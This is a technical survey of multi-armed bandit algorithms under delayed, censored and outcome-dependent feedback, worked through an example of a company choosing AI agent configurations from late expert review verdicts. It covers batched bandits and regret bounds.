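Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that the best achievable regret with a fixed delay is of order √((K + d)T), apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms, d is the delay and T is the number of rounds. The number of arms and the delay therefore add instead of multiplying. A single copy of Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, achieves this by using each verdict as soon as it arrives.

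Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. It corrects for unobserved outcomes by importance weighting, which divides each observed loss by the probability of having picked that arm. Suppose Exp3 picks arm 4 with probability 0.1 and the expert rejects the trajectory. Exp3 counts ten rejections against arm 4. Nine times out of ten it would have picked another arm and counted none against arm 4, so the estimate for that round is right on average, whatever happens in other rounds. Exp3 then multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−η × the counted loss), where η is the learning rate. When a verdict is late, Exp3 divides by the probability the arm had when it was picked, so the company has to store that probability.

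Delay still does some harm, because the probabilities change while a verdict is outstanding. The standard proof for Exp3 assumes that the learner picked the arm using its current probabilities, but the learner used the older ones it had when it made the choice. The extra regret due to delay comes from the difference between the two. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that if η is small enough, no arm's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d in one round, so over d rounds it can grow by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

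Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, extended the analysis to varying delays. If no single delay is too long, the regret of Exp3 is at most

(ln K)/η + η × (eKT/2 + D)

A small η makes the learner slow to react, which increases the first term. A large η makes it overreact to noisy estimates and lets the probabilities move further while verdicts are outstanding, which increases the second term. Choosing η to best balance the two terms gives regret of order √((KT + D) ln K), but requires knowing T and D in advance.

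Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, removed this requirement and improved the rate to

√(TK) + √(D log K)

In each round, their algorithm chooses the probabilities that minimize the estimated losses so far plus a penalty for concentrating on a few arms. The penalty combines one formula that suits bandits without delay and another that suits problems where the learner sees every arm's outcome. The second formula's learning rate depends on a running sum of the number of verdicts outstanding in each round, which the company can update as it goes. A verdict that is outstanding for 200 rounds adds 200 to this sum, so by the end the sum equals D. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved nearly the same rate for versions of Exp3 that also use only information available at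 each decision. Their bound holds with high probability as well as on average.

For the company, √(TK) is about 89 and √(dT log K) is about 745, which add up to 834, or about two thirds of BOLD's 1,268. With the 36 configurations from the last section, BOLD's figure rises to about 3,800, while the newer rate rises to about 1,465 because its delay term grows only with the logarithm of the number of arms.

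These figures leave out constants. The full bound in Zimmert and Seldin's theorem is 4√(TK) + √(8D log K), or about 2,460 in the example, which is more than the number of rounds. With a delay of 200 and four arms, the bound falls below the number of rounds only when the project is longer than about 3,000 rounds. The bound is useless as a forecast for the company, but the way it grows is informative because no algorithm can avoid that growth.

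### Why the penalty keeps growing

The √(TK) term is unavoidable because it applies even without delay. For the other term, Zimmert and Seldin sketch an argument that divides the project into blocks of d rounds. The opponent keeps each arm's outcomes the same within a block, and no verdict from a block arrives before the block ends. Even if the learner then sees the outcomes of all the arms, it is in effect playing T/d rounds that each count d times. Its regret is then of order d × √((T/d) log K), which equals √(dT log K).

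The example has ten blocks of ten working days. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin for every arm in every block to decide whether reviewers accept all of that arm's trajectories in the block or none. The company can expect 1,000 acceptances however it chooses arms. On average, the best of the four arms is accepted in about 6.6 of the ten blocks, which gives 1,321 acceptances. The expected regret under the delay is therefore about 321 for any algorithm, and at least one fixed sequence of verdicts must produce at least that much regret. With immediate verdicts, the company could try arms at the start of each block until reviewers accepted one, and it would usually get more acceptances than any single arm.

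When outcomes are stable, the company lacks information only for the first ten days, and loses about 30 acceptances if it spreads its choices. In the coin-tossing example, earlier verdicts don't help with the current block, so the company starts without information every ten days. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the loss grows with √T rather than with T. If the project is ten times as long, the expected regret rises from 321 to about 1,030, whereas with stable outcomes the loss from delay does not change.

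### Skipping very late verdicts

The total delay D can be a misleading measure when a few verdicts are extremely late. If every verdict came back immediately except the first, which took the whole project, D would be about 2,000 and √(D log K) about 53. Yet the company would be missing information about only one trajectory, and it can lose at most one acceptance in one round.

Thune and colleagues therefore put Exp3 inside a program called Skipper, which discards every verdict that takes longer than a set threshold. The bound then adds 1 for each discarded round and counts only the delays of the rest. In the case above, skipping replaces 53 with 1. It also helps when more verdicts are late. If the verdicts on the first 76 trajectories, less than four days' work, arrived only at the end of the project, √(D log K) would be about 455, but skipping them would add at most 76 to the bound. Skipping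 does not help when all delays are equal, as in the company's own case.

The threshold is hard to choose without knowing the delays. Thune and colleagues solved this for cases where each delay is known when the learner chooses an action. Their examples are a laboratory with a known backlog and medical images that doctors label according to their work schedules. A review team that quoted a reliable return date for each file would also qualify.

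Zimmert and Seldin dropped this condition as well. Their algorithm stops counting a verdict as outstanding once it has been pending for more than √(S/log K) rounds, where S is the running sum of outstanding verdicts. When S reaches 100,000, the limit for four arms is about 269 rounds, or 13 working days. The limit affects only the learning rate, so a verdict that arrives later still improves the estimates. Skipping a round in this way does not free any reviewer's time. The algorithm's regret is of order √(TK) plus the smallest possible sum of the number of skipped rounds and √(D log K) for the remaining rounds. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

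### When the company does not know which model applies

The company can't tell in advance whether its reviewers' standards will stay the same. If they change, successive elimination may permanently drop an arm that later becomes the best, but an adversarial algorithm may explore far more than necessary if they don't. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms have a guarantee for each case, and the company can use them without knowing which case applies.

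Masoudian and colleagues gave the first such result with delayed feedback by changing the learning rates in Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm. The new rates are low enough that no arm's probability can more than double while a verdict is outstanding. The company has to know the longest delay in advance to set them. If a single verdict takes the whole project to arrive, both guarantees grow in proportion to T. This is a weakness of the algorithm, because it hardly learns when its rates are low enough to allow for such a delay.

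*A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm ... with Robustness to Excessive Delays* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2023) removed the need to know any delay. Its algorithm ignores verdicts that take too long, which limits the time over which the probabilities can drift. It also sets a minimum for the probabilities used in importance weighting, so that a rarely chosen arm cannot produce an enormous estimate, though this makes the estimates slightly biased. The guarantee depends on how many verdicts are outstanding, not on how long they are delayed. For example, if only the first verdict is late and its delay is T, the largest number outstanding at once, σmax, is still 1.

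Both algorithms have a weak guarantee when outcomes are stable. For each inferior arm with gap Δ, the delay adds a term of order σmax/(Δ log K) to the regret bound, for a total of about 2,645 in the company's case. This term grows as the gap shrinks, even though playing a slightly worse arm for ten days adds little regret. In the adversarial case, the 2023 algorithm's delay term can also exceed the lower bound by a factor of K^(1/3).

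Schlisselberg and colleagues removed both weaknesses in May 2025, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm has the average-gap delay term described earlier when outcomes are stable, and a delay term of only √D when they are adversarial. It starts as successive elimination but keeps trying eliminated arms to detect any that improve. It halves the probability of trying an eliminated arm after each phase without signs of improvement, and doubles it, up to its starting value, when the arm does much better than before. After enough signs of improvement, or if the remaining arms' results appear inconsistent with fixed acceptance rates, it switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm.

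One of the algorithm's tests checks whether the regret so far is too large for stable outcomes. The threshold includes the term 272√(KT log T), which is about 67,000 in the example, so this test could never trigger a switch in a project of 2,000 rounds, and the guarantee is informative only for much longer projects.

| Algorithm | Separate guarantee for stable outcomes | Must know in advance, besides K |
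|---|---|---|
| BOLD | No | Nothing about the delays |
| Exp3 with Skipper (Thune and colleagues) | No | T and D, or each delay at the time of the choice |
| Zimmert and Seldin | No | Nothing |
| Masoudian and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | The longest delay |
| Masoudian and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Nothing |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Yes, close to the best possible | T |

*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, August 2026) gives similar results for arms that form a continuous range, such as a numerical setting of the agent, where nearby values have similar outcomes. Delay adds about √D to the regret whether outcomes are stable or adversarial, but the algorithm for the adversarial case must be given D and a measure of the problem's difficulty in advance.

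*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) covers learners that make a sequence of decisions in each attempt. The learner sees its whole trajectory immediately but receives the losses only later, just as a company can read an agent's record before the expert's verdict arrives. The algorithm's guarantee again depends on the total delay, not the longest single delay.

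## Verdicts that are censored, lost or timed by the outcome

Suppose configurations A and B have acceptance rates of 70 and 60 percent, the same as arms 1 and 2 in the example. The company has sent 100 trajectories from each for review. Reviewers have returned all the rejections, but only 40 percent of A's acceptances and 80 percent of B's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances returned | 28 | 48 |
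| Rejections returned | 30 | 40 |
| Verdicts outstanding | 42 | 12 |
| Average of returned verdicts | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The worse configuration looks better. Sending more trajectories would not help while the same shares stay missing, because the averages would settle at 0.48 and 0.55. If experts accept a share μ of an arm's work, and a share p of those acceptances has returned along with every rejection, the average of the returned verdicts is

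pμ / (1 − μ + pμ)

The odds of acceptance among returned verdicts are p times the true odds. The true odds are 2.33 for A and 1.5 for B, so A's observed average falls below B's whenever A's p is less than about 64 percent of B's. If p were the same for both arms, both averages would be too low, but A's would still be higher.

The formula comes from *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026), which studies services that confirm right and wrong answers at different speeds. In one simulation with four models that classify handwritten digits, the service reported every error but confirmed only 5 percent of the best model's correct answers. That model's accuracy among the returned verdicts settled at 0.661, below that of the two weakest models, although its true accuracy was about 0.975 by the formula.

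### "Not yet" and "never"

Online advertisers want to know whether a person who saw an ad eventually bought the product, which they call a conversion. They receive a signal only when the person buys, so until then they can't tell whether the purchase is still to come or will never happen. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. A review team has the same problem if its experts sign off on good work and don't respond to the rest.

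Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fitted one model to the chance of a conversion and another to its delay. In data from the advertising company Criteo, only 35 percent of conversions came within an hour, and about 13 percent came more than two weeks after the ad. An exponential distribution described the delays reasonably well. With that distribution, and in the terms of expert review, the likelihood has two kinds of term:

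- an acceptance that arrived after d days contributes μ × λe^(−λd)
- a file that has been silent for s days contributes (1 − μ) + μe^(−λs)

Here μ is the acceptance rate and 1/λ is the mean delay. The second term sums the chance that no acceptance will ever come and the chance that one is still on its way. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ and λ that make the whole record most probable.

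The model also gives the chance that a file with no response so far will still be accepted. With an acceptance rate of 70 percent and a mean delay of ten working days, that chance falls to 59 percent after five days of silence, 46 percent after ten and 10 percent after thirty. Silence is therefore almost no evidence of rejection at first but becomes strong evidence as it lengthens.

### Dividing by the probability of arrival

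*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) turned this into a bandit problem. The queue method of Joulani and colleagues fails here because every verdict that arrives is an acceptance, so every arm's average is 1. Vernade and colleagues instead divide an arm's acceptances by the number of verdicts that should have arrived by now. They calculate that number by adding up, over the arm's past trajectories, the probability that an acceptance would already have come back. They also allow a cutoff window, after which the learner can no longer observe an acceptance, so the probability for older trajectories stops rising.

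For example, the company may have sent 60 trajectories from arm 1 long enough ago that 80 percent of their acceptances would have arrived, and another 40 recently enough that only 50 percent would have. The corrected count is 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 68. If 48 acceptances have arrived so far, dividing by all 100 trajectories gives an acceptance rate of 0.48, while dividing by 68 gives 0.71, which is close to the true rate.

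The correction also corrects the estimates in the opening example if the company knows the arrival probabilities. A's 28 acceptances divided by 40 give 0.70, and B's 48 divided by 80 give 0.60. But Vernade and colleagues assume one known delay distribution for all arms. If the company pooled its records and used 60 percent for both, it would estimate A at 0.47 and B at 0.80, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to 33. An error that multiplies every arm's estimate by the same factor does less harm because it preserves their order, though some estimates may exceed 1.

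Even knowing the correct probability that an acceptance arrives within the window doesn't restore the missing information. Vernade and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the censored problem is as hard as an ordinary bandit in which every acceptance rate is multiplied by that probability. If half of the acceptances arrive in time, rates of 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.30. Their lower bound implies that the learner then needs about four times as many trials of arm 2 as it would with complete verdicts. If reviewers reported rejections explicitly and half of all verdicts went missing at random, twice as many trials would be enough. The censored problem needs more because silence can mean either a rejection or a late acceptance, an ambiguity a team could remove by having reviewers record every rejection.

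The delay distribution need not be known if it is the same for every arm. In *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018) count a choice as a failure if no acceptance arrives within a window of w rounds, and they ignore later signals. Their estimated acceptance rates are all too low by the same factor p, the probability that a verdict arrives within the window, so they can choose among the arms without calculating p. They widen the confidence intervals to allow for the w most recent choices, whose verdicts may still arrive within the window.

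A longer window raises p but leaves more of the recent choices unresolved. If the mean delay is known, a window of twice the mean makes p at least one half, whatever the distribution of delays. In the company's case, that is 400 rounds, or 20 working days. With n features, regret is at most of order (n√T + nw)/p, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for K separate arms is of order √(KT/p), which depends less strongly on p, and they suspect the upper bound is loose. How to adjust the window while learning remains an open problem.

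If the delay distributions are unknown and differ between arms, the acceptances alone cannot identify the acceptance rates. A's 28 acceptances out of 100 are consistent with a 70 percent acceptance rate if 40 percent of the acceptances have arrived, or with a 28 percent rate if all of them have. The PatientBandits algorithm mentioned earlier, from *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Gael, Vernade and colleagues, 2020), therefore assumes that the delays have tails no heavier than a Pareto distribution with a known exponent. To use it, the company would have to know roughly how late its latest verdicts could be.

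### Filling in missing verdicts with 0 and 1

In most review systems rejections come back, though perhaps at a different speed from acceptances. Lancewicki and colleagues gave the first bandit algorithm for this case that lets the delay depend on the outcome in any way. Their algorithm, optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination (OPSE), calculates two averages for each arm over all its trajectories, including those still under review. The lower average counts each missing verdict as a rejection (0), and the upper average counts it as an acceptance (1).

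In the opening example, this gives a range of 0.28 to 0.70 for A and 0.48 to 0.60 for B. The true rates lie inside these ranges whatever the outstanding verdicts are. Because the ranges overlap, OPSE keeps both arms, even before it adds the usual margin for sampling error. It can drop B only when A's lower average exceeds 0.60, which requires more than 60 of A's 70 acceptances to be back.

OPSE must therefore wait for nearly all the verdicts. When delay is unrelated to the outcome, the learner can work with a representative half of them, but here the missing share itself widens the range. Apart from constants, the regret bound for OPSE is

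(ln T)/Δ₂ + … + (ln T)/Δ_K + (ln K) × (W + W*)

where W is the longest wait for any inferior arm and W* is the wait for the best arm. For an inferior arm with gap Δ, the wait lasts until a share 1 − Δ/4 of its verdicts has arrived, and the best arm's wait uses the smallest gap. For arm 2, whose gap is 0.1, that share is 97.5 percent. If a tenth of the files never came back, the wait would be infinite and the guarantee would be empty. The same loss adds only about 15 acceptances, before constants, when it is unrelated to the verdict.

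Part of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose reviewers never return verdicts on 10 percent of the trajectories from each configuration, and the missing verdicts are all acceptances for A and all rejections for B. For every 100 trajectories, the company then sees 60 acceptances and 30 rejections from each. It would see the same counts if the missing verdicts were rejections for A and acceptances for B, which would make B the better configuration. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases, so any algorithm must lose at least 100 acceptances over 2,000 rounds in at least one of them.

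Lancewicki and colleagues prove their lower bound with a similar pair of problems, except that the hidden verdicts eventually arrive. The share of verdicts that are late is 2Δ, twice the gap between the arms, and until they arrive the two arms look identical. Any algorithm can lose at least half the gap times the delay. With a gap of 0.1, if the slowest fifth of the verdicts took 50 working days, or 1,000 rounds, the loss would be at least 50 acceptances. The upper bound for OPSE does not multiply the delay by the gap, but they conjecture that a better analysis would give a bound that does.

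Another simulation used three arms over 60,000 rounds, with gaps between 0.15 and 0.25. Successes on the best arm and failures on the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best arm, so its regret kept growing for the rest of the run. UCB favored the wrong arms early and never made up the loss. OPSE had lower regret than UCB over 100 runs.

### When the best arm stays silent

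If the best arm's acceptances never return, A's lower average would stay at 0.28 and OPSE could never drop B. Han avoids this by using only the upper average, which counts every missing verdict as an acceptance. The learner can then identify an inferior arm once enough of its rejections return, without any verdicts on the best arm. In the opening example, every rejection is back, so the upper averages of 0.70 and 0.60 equal the true rates.

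Han's algorithm, Balanced Historical Optimism, keeps each arm's lowest upper confidence bound so far. Among the arms whose bounds are close to the highest, it plays the one it has played least. This balancing makes it less likely than UCB to repeat one choice throughout a long delay. The regret bound depends only on the inferior arms' delays, provided the share of missing verdicts on each inferior arm eventually falls below that arm's gap. If the missing share equals the gap, as with the 10 percent of files that never return, regret can grow in proportion to T. Only missing rejections count toward this limit, because the algorithm already treats a missing acceptance correctly.

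Such caution is a drawback in a short project. The theorem multiplies the learning term by 18,473, so it guarantees nothing useful over 2,000 rounds. Han also tested 59 patterns of delay and loss. Han's algorithm had lower average regret than OPSE in 56 of them and tied in the other three, but a simpler optimistic rule without the balancing did better than it in 40. In the 24 patterns where feedback from the best arm arrived only when it failed, successive elimination dropped that arm in all 768 runs.

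In the digit experiment, a UCB rule that averaged the returned verdicts without correction did better than Han's algorithm up to 16,384 rounds when only the best model's successes were hidden, but worse by 65,536 rounds. When the two best models' successes were hidden, its regret at 65,536 rounds was 133 to 168 percent of the regret from choosing evenly among the models. A company may therefore be able to ignore the bias in a short project, but the result depends heavily on which verdicts are missing.

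### When the delay is the outcome

In cancer trials, doctors often measure progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. A result of 300 days is known only after 300 days, so the worst results arrive first. The worst results would also arrive first if the company scored a code change by the number of days before someone had to reverse it.

An average of completed results leaves out the fact that a patient who is still well after 100 days has survived at least that long. Tang, Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Strongly Reward-Dependent Delays*, use this information by choosing a cutoff and, for each choice older than the cutoff, recording the smaller of its true value and the cutoff. That number is known even if the verdict is still missing.

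The cutoff has to grow because averages of durations capped at the cutoff can put the arms in the wrong order. Suppose half the changes from one configuration last 10 days and half last 90, while every change from another lasts 40. The first has the higher true average, 50 days against 40. With a cutoff of 30 days, the averages become 20 and 30, and the first is higher only when the cutoff passes 70 days. Tang and colleagues raise the cutoff very slowly with the number of rounds. Their regret bound matches the one for immediate feedback except for a factor that grows more slowly than a logarithm. For bounded outcomes, the extra regret is only proportional to the sum of the gaps.

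The delay can also be the loss itself, as when a network sends data along a slow route. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, found that late feedback then adds only about the best arm's mean delay to the regret. The best arm is the fastest route, so its results come back soonest on average. The learner can also tell that a route is slow before its result arrives, from how long it has already waited.

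This advantage disappears when arms share features. In their 2026 paper on linear bandits, Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that the extra regret can be as large as the longest possible delay even if the best arm has no delay. An earlier algorithm in *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) achieves that rate, so no algorithm can guarantee a better one. For general outcome-dependent delays, the delay term is the largest mean delay multiplied by the square root of the number of features. For the company's 36 configurations with ten features, that raises the term from 200 to about 630, before constants and logarithms.

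### Verdicts without labels

Reviewers might return only a daily total, such as "13 accepted", without saying which files the total covers. Pike-Burke and others studied this problem, called aggregated anonymous feedback, in 2018. When outcomes are stable and the mean delay is known, their guarantees are comparable to those Joulani and colleagues obtained for labeled verdicts.

When verdicts arrive only as totals, playing one arm in long blocks helps match them to the right arm. If the company used a single configuration for 20 working days and every verdict took ten working days, the totals from the first half of the block would belong to the previous configuration and those from the second half to the current one. If the delays varied, verdicts on the two configurations would overlap, but longer blocks would reduce the share credited to the wrong arm. Blocks also delay the comparison between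 arms, so attaching a file number to each verdict is better where possible.

The problem is harder if outcomes can change arbitrarily. Cesa-Bianchi and others found in 2018 that a delay of d then multiplies the regret by √d if verdicts are anonymous, but only adds a term to it if they are labeled. Their model also allows the outcome of one choice to arrive in parts over several rounds.

A panel of reviewers creates a different kind of partial result, because three experts may judge the same trajectory and reply on different days. In *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the learner use each reply as soon as it arrives, with the importance weighting of Exp3. Their main algorithm needs the number of users and the longest delay in advance. It keeps the replies separate and labeled, so the company would not have to wait for the slowest reviewer.

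### Late and lost comparisons

Experts often find it easier to say which of two pieces of work is better than to judge one on its own. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and receives only a preference between them. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that arrive late or not at all. The learner discards any preference that takes longer than a fixed window. It must be given the probability that a preference arrives in time, which is the same for every pair.

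A common model of preferences gives each arm a hidden score and uses a logistic curve to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that one arm is preferred. Because the curve is not a straight line, the learner can't treat missing preferences as zeros and rescale the fitted scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues instead correct for the missing preferences in the function that the learner minimizes to fit the scores. Suppose the first arm would win 60 of 100 comparisons, but only half of the preferences arrive, including 30 wins for the first arm. Each of those 30 wins counts double, which restores the 60, and the second arm gets the remaining weight of 40.

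This formula counts a comparison that the first arm lost the same as one whose verdict never arrived, so the method discards information the reviewer supplied. The regret bound is the usual rate multiplied by the window length and divided by the arrival probability, so delay worsens the bound more here than in the additive bounds for separate arms. The correction fails if the arrival probability depends on the pair, or if reviewers answer quickly when one side is obviously better and delay close comparisons.

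### Which cases fit expert review

Reviewers may reject quickly when they notice an obvious error, but have to read the whole record before they accept. The missing verdicts are then mostly acceptances, as in the opening example, and counting them as acceptances gives nearly the right answer. If reviewers instead accept quickly and take days to document a rejection, the missing verdicts are mostly rejections. Counting them as acceptances then overstates every arm's acceptance rate, especially for the arms with the largest backlogs of rejections. The company can find out which pattern it has by comparing the acceptance rates of early and late verdicts in a group of files old enough for all the verdicts to be in.

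Abandoned reviews are less harmful if reviewers drop files for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a change of job. Lancewicki and colleagues call this packet loss, after data that a network fails to deliver. In one of their tests, feedback on the best of ten arms arrived 10 percent of the time, while feedback on the others always arrived. The phased version of successive elimination described earlier had lower regret in this test than the ordinary version. But reviewers may give up on a file because the record is long, confused or poor. If so, the loss depends on the outcome, and waiting longer will not remove the bias.

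Long trajectories can bias early results even if reviewers treat every file alike. Short tasks finish first, so they are overrepresented in the early results, and agents tend to do better on them. OpenAI estimated that its own agents succeeded on 46 percent of shorter tasks and 35 percent of longer ones. At those rates, a configuration with an even split of short and long tasks would have a true success rate of about 40 percent, but its early average could be 46 percent. If two configurations were equally good, the one that was slower on long tasks would look better at first. The bandit experiments described here use simulated delays or data from other fields, so they don't show how large this effect is in agent evaluations.

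This bias is easier to correct than the others, because the company knows roughly how long a task is before it starts. It can compare configurations on tasks of similar length, or use past records to estimate a separate arrival probability for each length, an extension that Vernade and colleagues suggest for advertising data. Among tasks of similar length, the remaining differences in delay may have little to do with the verdict. But if stuck agents run until they reach a time limit, failures would still finish last, even among tasks of the same length.

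## How few rounds of review are enough

The timing biases in the last section arise when a learner uses early verdicts while others are still missing. A learner can avoid them by sending trajectories for review in groups and waiting for every verdict in a group before changing its plan. Fast and slow verdicts then count equally, though verdicts that never return remain a problem. The drawback is that the learner can change its plan only a few times, but this is nearly enough when acceptance rates are stable.

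### Batches and delay

In a batched bandit, the learner divides its T rounds into M batches and fixes all the choices in a batch before it sees any of that batch's verdicts. With M = T this is the ordinary bandit problem, and with M = 1 the learner can't use any verdicts. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues took the model in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2015) from clinical trials, in which doctors treat a group of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next stage.

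Batching delays feedback. If verdicts arrive when a batch of 100 trajectories ends, the first trajectory waits 99 rounds for its verdict and the last waits none. In the earlier sections reviewers impose the delays, but a batched learner sets its own batch sizes, so it can keep batches short while information is valuable and make the last one very long. In the three-batch plan worked out below, 1,325 verdicts are outstanding at the end, over six times the peak in the running example. This does little harm because the learner has stopped exploring by then.

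The model also assumes that verdicts come back as soon as a batch ends. The company's reviewers take ten working days, so the company must either pause after each batch or continue with the old plan while it waits. Starting new work as each verdict returns would avoid the pause, but the company would no longer be making its choices in batches.

### Batched successive elimination

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, adapted successive elimination to this setting. Their algorithm, BaSE, works as follows:

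1. Before starting, the learner fixes the rounds t₁, t₂, …, t_M at which the batches end, with t_M = T. These rounds form the grid.
2. In each batch except the last, it plays every remaining arm equally often.
3. When the verdicts are in, it averages all the verdicts so far on each remaining arm. It drops any arm whose average is below the highest by at least √(γ ln(TK)/n), where n is the number of verdicts on each arm and γ sets how cautious the test is.
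4. In the last batch, it plays only the arm with the highest average.

Unlike ordinary successive elimination, BaSE commits to one arm for the last batch, because verdicts from that batch arrive too late to use. Perchet and colleagues use the same step in their two-arm algorithms and call it going "for broke".

### Where the batches should end

The best grid depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know. One approach is to choose the grid that limits the loss under the worst possible gaps.

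After t rounds, each arm has about t/K verdicts. That is too few to separate arms whose gap is smaller than about √(K/t), so an arm with such a gap may still be in play. In the batch that ends at round t_m, the learner has verdicts only from the first t_(m−1) rounds, and it can lose up to about

t_m × √(K/t_(m−1))

apart from constants and logarithms. In the first batch it has no verdicts, so it can lose up to about t₁. If one batch had a larger worst-case loss than the others, the learner could shorten that batch and lengthen another. The best grid therefore makes these losses equal. Leaving out the factor √K and calling the common value a, this gives

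t₁ = a,  t₂ = a√t₁ = a^(3/2),  t₃ = a√t₂ = a^(7/4)

Each exponent is 1 plus half of the previous one, so t_M = a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). Since the last batch ends at round T,

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

which is also the order of the worst-case regret. For the company with M = 3, a is about 77. The first batch ends after 77 trajectories, the second after 77 × √77, or about 675, and the third after 77 × √675, or 2,000.

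| Batches M | Exponent of T | Batches end after | T raised to the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 159; 2,000 | 159 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 77; 675; 2,000 | 77 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 58; 437; 1,205; 2,000 | 58 |
| No limit | 1/2 | every round | 45 |

The exponent is larger than 1/2 by 1/(2^(M+1) − 2), an excess that falls by more than half with each added batch. Compared with √T, the limit on batches multiplies the regret by

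e^(ln T / (2^(M+1) − 2))

This factor stays below a fixed constant once 2^M is about as large as ln T, which happens when M is about log₂(ln T), so order log log T batches are enough. The value of log₂(ln T) grows very slowly, from about 2.9 for 2,000 rounds, where three batches give a factor of 1.7, to about 4.4 for a billion rounds, where five batches give a factor of 1.4.

### The grid in the example

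These figures describe how the worst case grows, but the company's own losses follow a different pattern. By the rough argument above, BaSE should drop arm 4 after the first batch, because its gap of 0.3 is more than √(4/77) = 0.23. The actual test is much stricter and, with γ = 1, the value in Gao and colleagues' experiments, requires an arm to trail the leader by 0.69 after the first batch. Their proof requires γ of at least 12, which raises the margin to 2.4, a margin no arm can reach because acceptance rates can't differ by more than 1. The proof assumes outcomes with a variance of 1, and accept-or-reject verdicts vary less, but even a quarter of that γ gives a margin of 1.2.

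The company would therefore almost certainly try all four arms equally until round 675, which loses about 101 acceptances. By then arm 1 has the highest average about 97 percent of the time. In the remaining cases the company picks a worse arm, which raises the expected loss to about 105. With only two batches, the company commits after 159 trajectories. It then picks a worse arm nearly one time in five, but its expected loss is only about 62, of which 24 comes from exploring and 38 from picking the wrong arm.

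Two batches do better than three here, contrary to the table. An extra batch helps only if the first verdicts let the learner drop some arms, and 19 verdicts per arm are too few for BaSE's test to do that, so the third batch only prolongs the even split. A company that used more than two batches at this scale would need a less cautious test. The average of 62 also doesn't show the risk of committing to arm 2 by bad luck, which loses 184 acceptances in the last batch.

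The review delay raises these losses or lengthens the project. If the company pauses for ten working days after the first of two batches, it loses no extra acceptances but finishes ten days later. If it keeps dividing trajectories evenly while it waits, it explores for another 200 rounds and its expected loss rises from 62 to about 88. Both losses are below the earlier estimate of about 97 for UCB1 with immediate verdicts, so one well-timed review can do as well as continuous feedback in a project this short.

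Gao and colleagues tested longer projects, with 50,000 rounds and three arms whose mean outcomes were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. They compared the worst-case grid above with batches of equal size and with batches that grow by a constant factor. The worst-case grid usually had the lowest regret, and with four batches, BaSE's regret was close to that of UCB1, which received feedback after every round. Perchet and colleagues say that clinical trials usually have batches of equal size. With three equal batches, the company would explore until round 1,333.

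### Why no other grid does better

The same balancing argument proves that the exponent cannot be improved. Gao and colleagues consider a set of problems in which arm 1 is always better than most arms by Δ. In all but one of the problems, some other arm is better than arm 1 by Δ, and the learner has to find out which. Before batch m, the learner has t_(m−1) verdicts to divide among the K − 1 candidates. If Δ is about √(K/t_(m−1)), those verdicts are too few to identify the best arm, and the learner plays a wrong arm for a constant share of the batch. In at least one of the problems, it then loses an amount of order √K × t_m/√t_(m−1).

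No grid can keep the ratio t_m/√t_(m−1) small for every batch. If t₁ and all the later ratios were below a, then t₂ would be below a^(3/2), t₃ below a^(7/4), and the last batch would end before round T. Any fixed grid therefore has regret of at least order √K × a, and order log log T batches are necessary as well as sufficient. Perchet and colleagues had already shown this for two arms, apart from logarithmic factors. They cite much older work by Somerville and Maurice, who found the rate T^(2/3) for two batches.

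A learner might do better with an adaptive grid, which sets the length of each batch after seeing the earlier verdicts. The proof is harder because no single set of problems is hard for every such learner, so Gao and colleagues construct the problems to suit the learner's rule. Their lower bound for adaptive grids is smaller by a factor of M², or 9 for three batches, and they leave open whether any learner can achieve that improvement. Since M never needs to exceed order log T, a learner could gain at most a power of log T, so adaptive grids still need order log log T batches.

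### Clear gaps need more batches

Regret of order √T is good for the hardest gaps but poor when one option is clearly better. For a fixed gap Δ, an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of only about (ln T)/Δ, and a plan whose first batch grows like T^(4/7) cannot match that when T is large.

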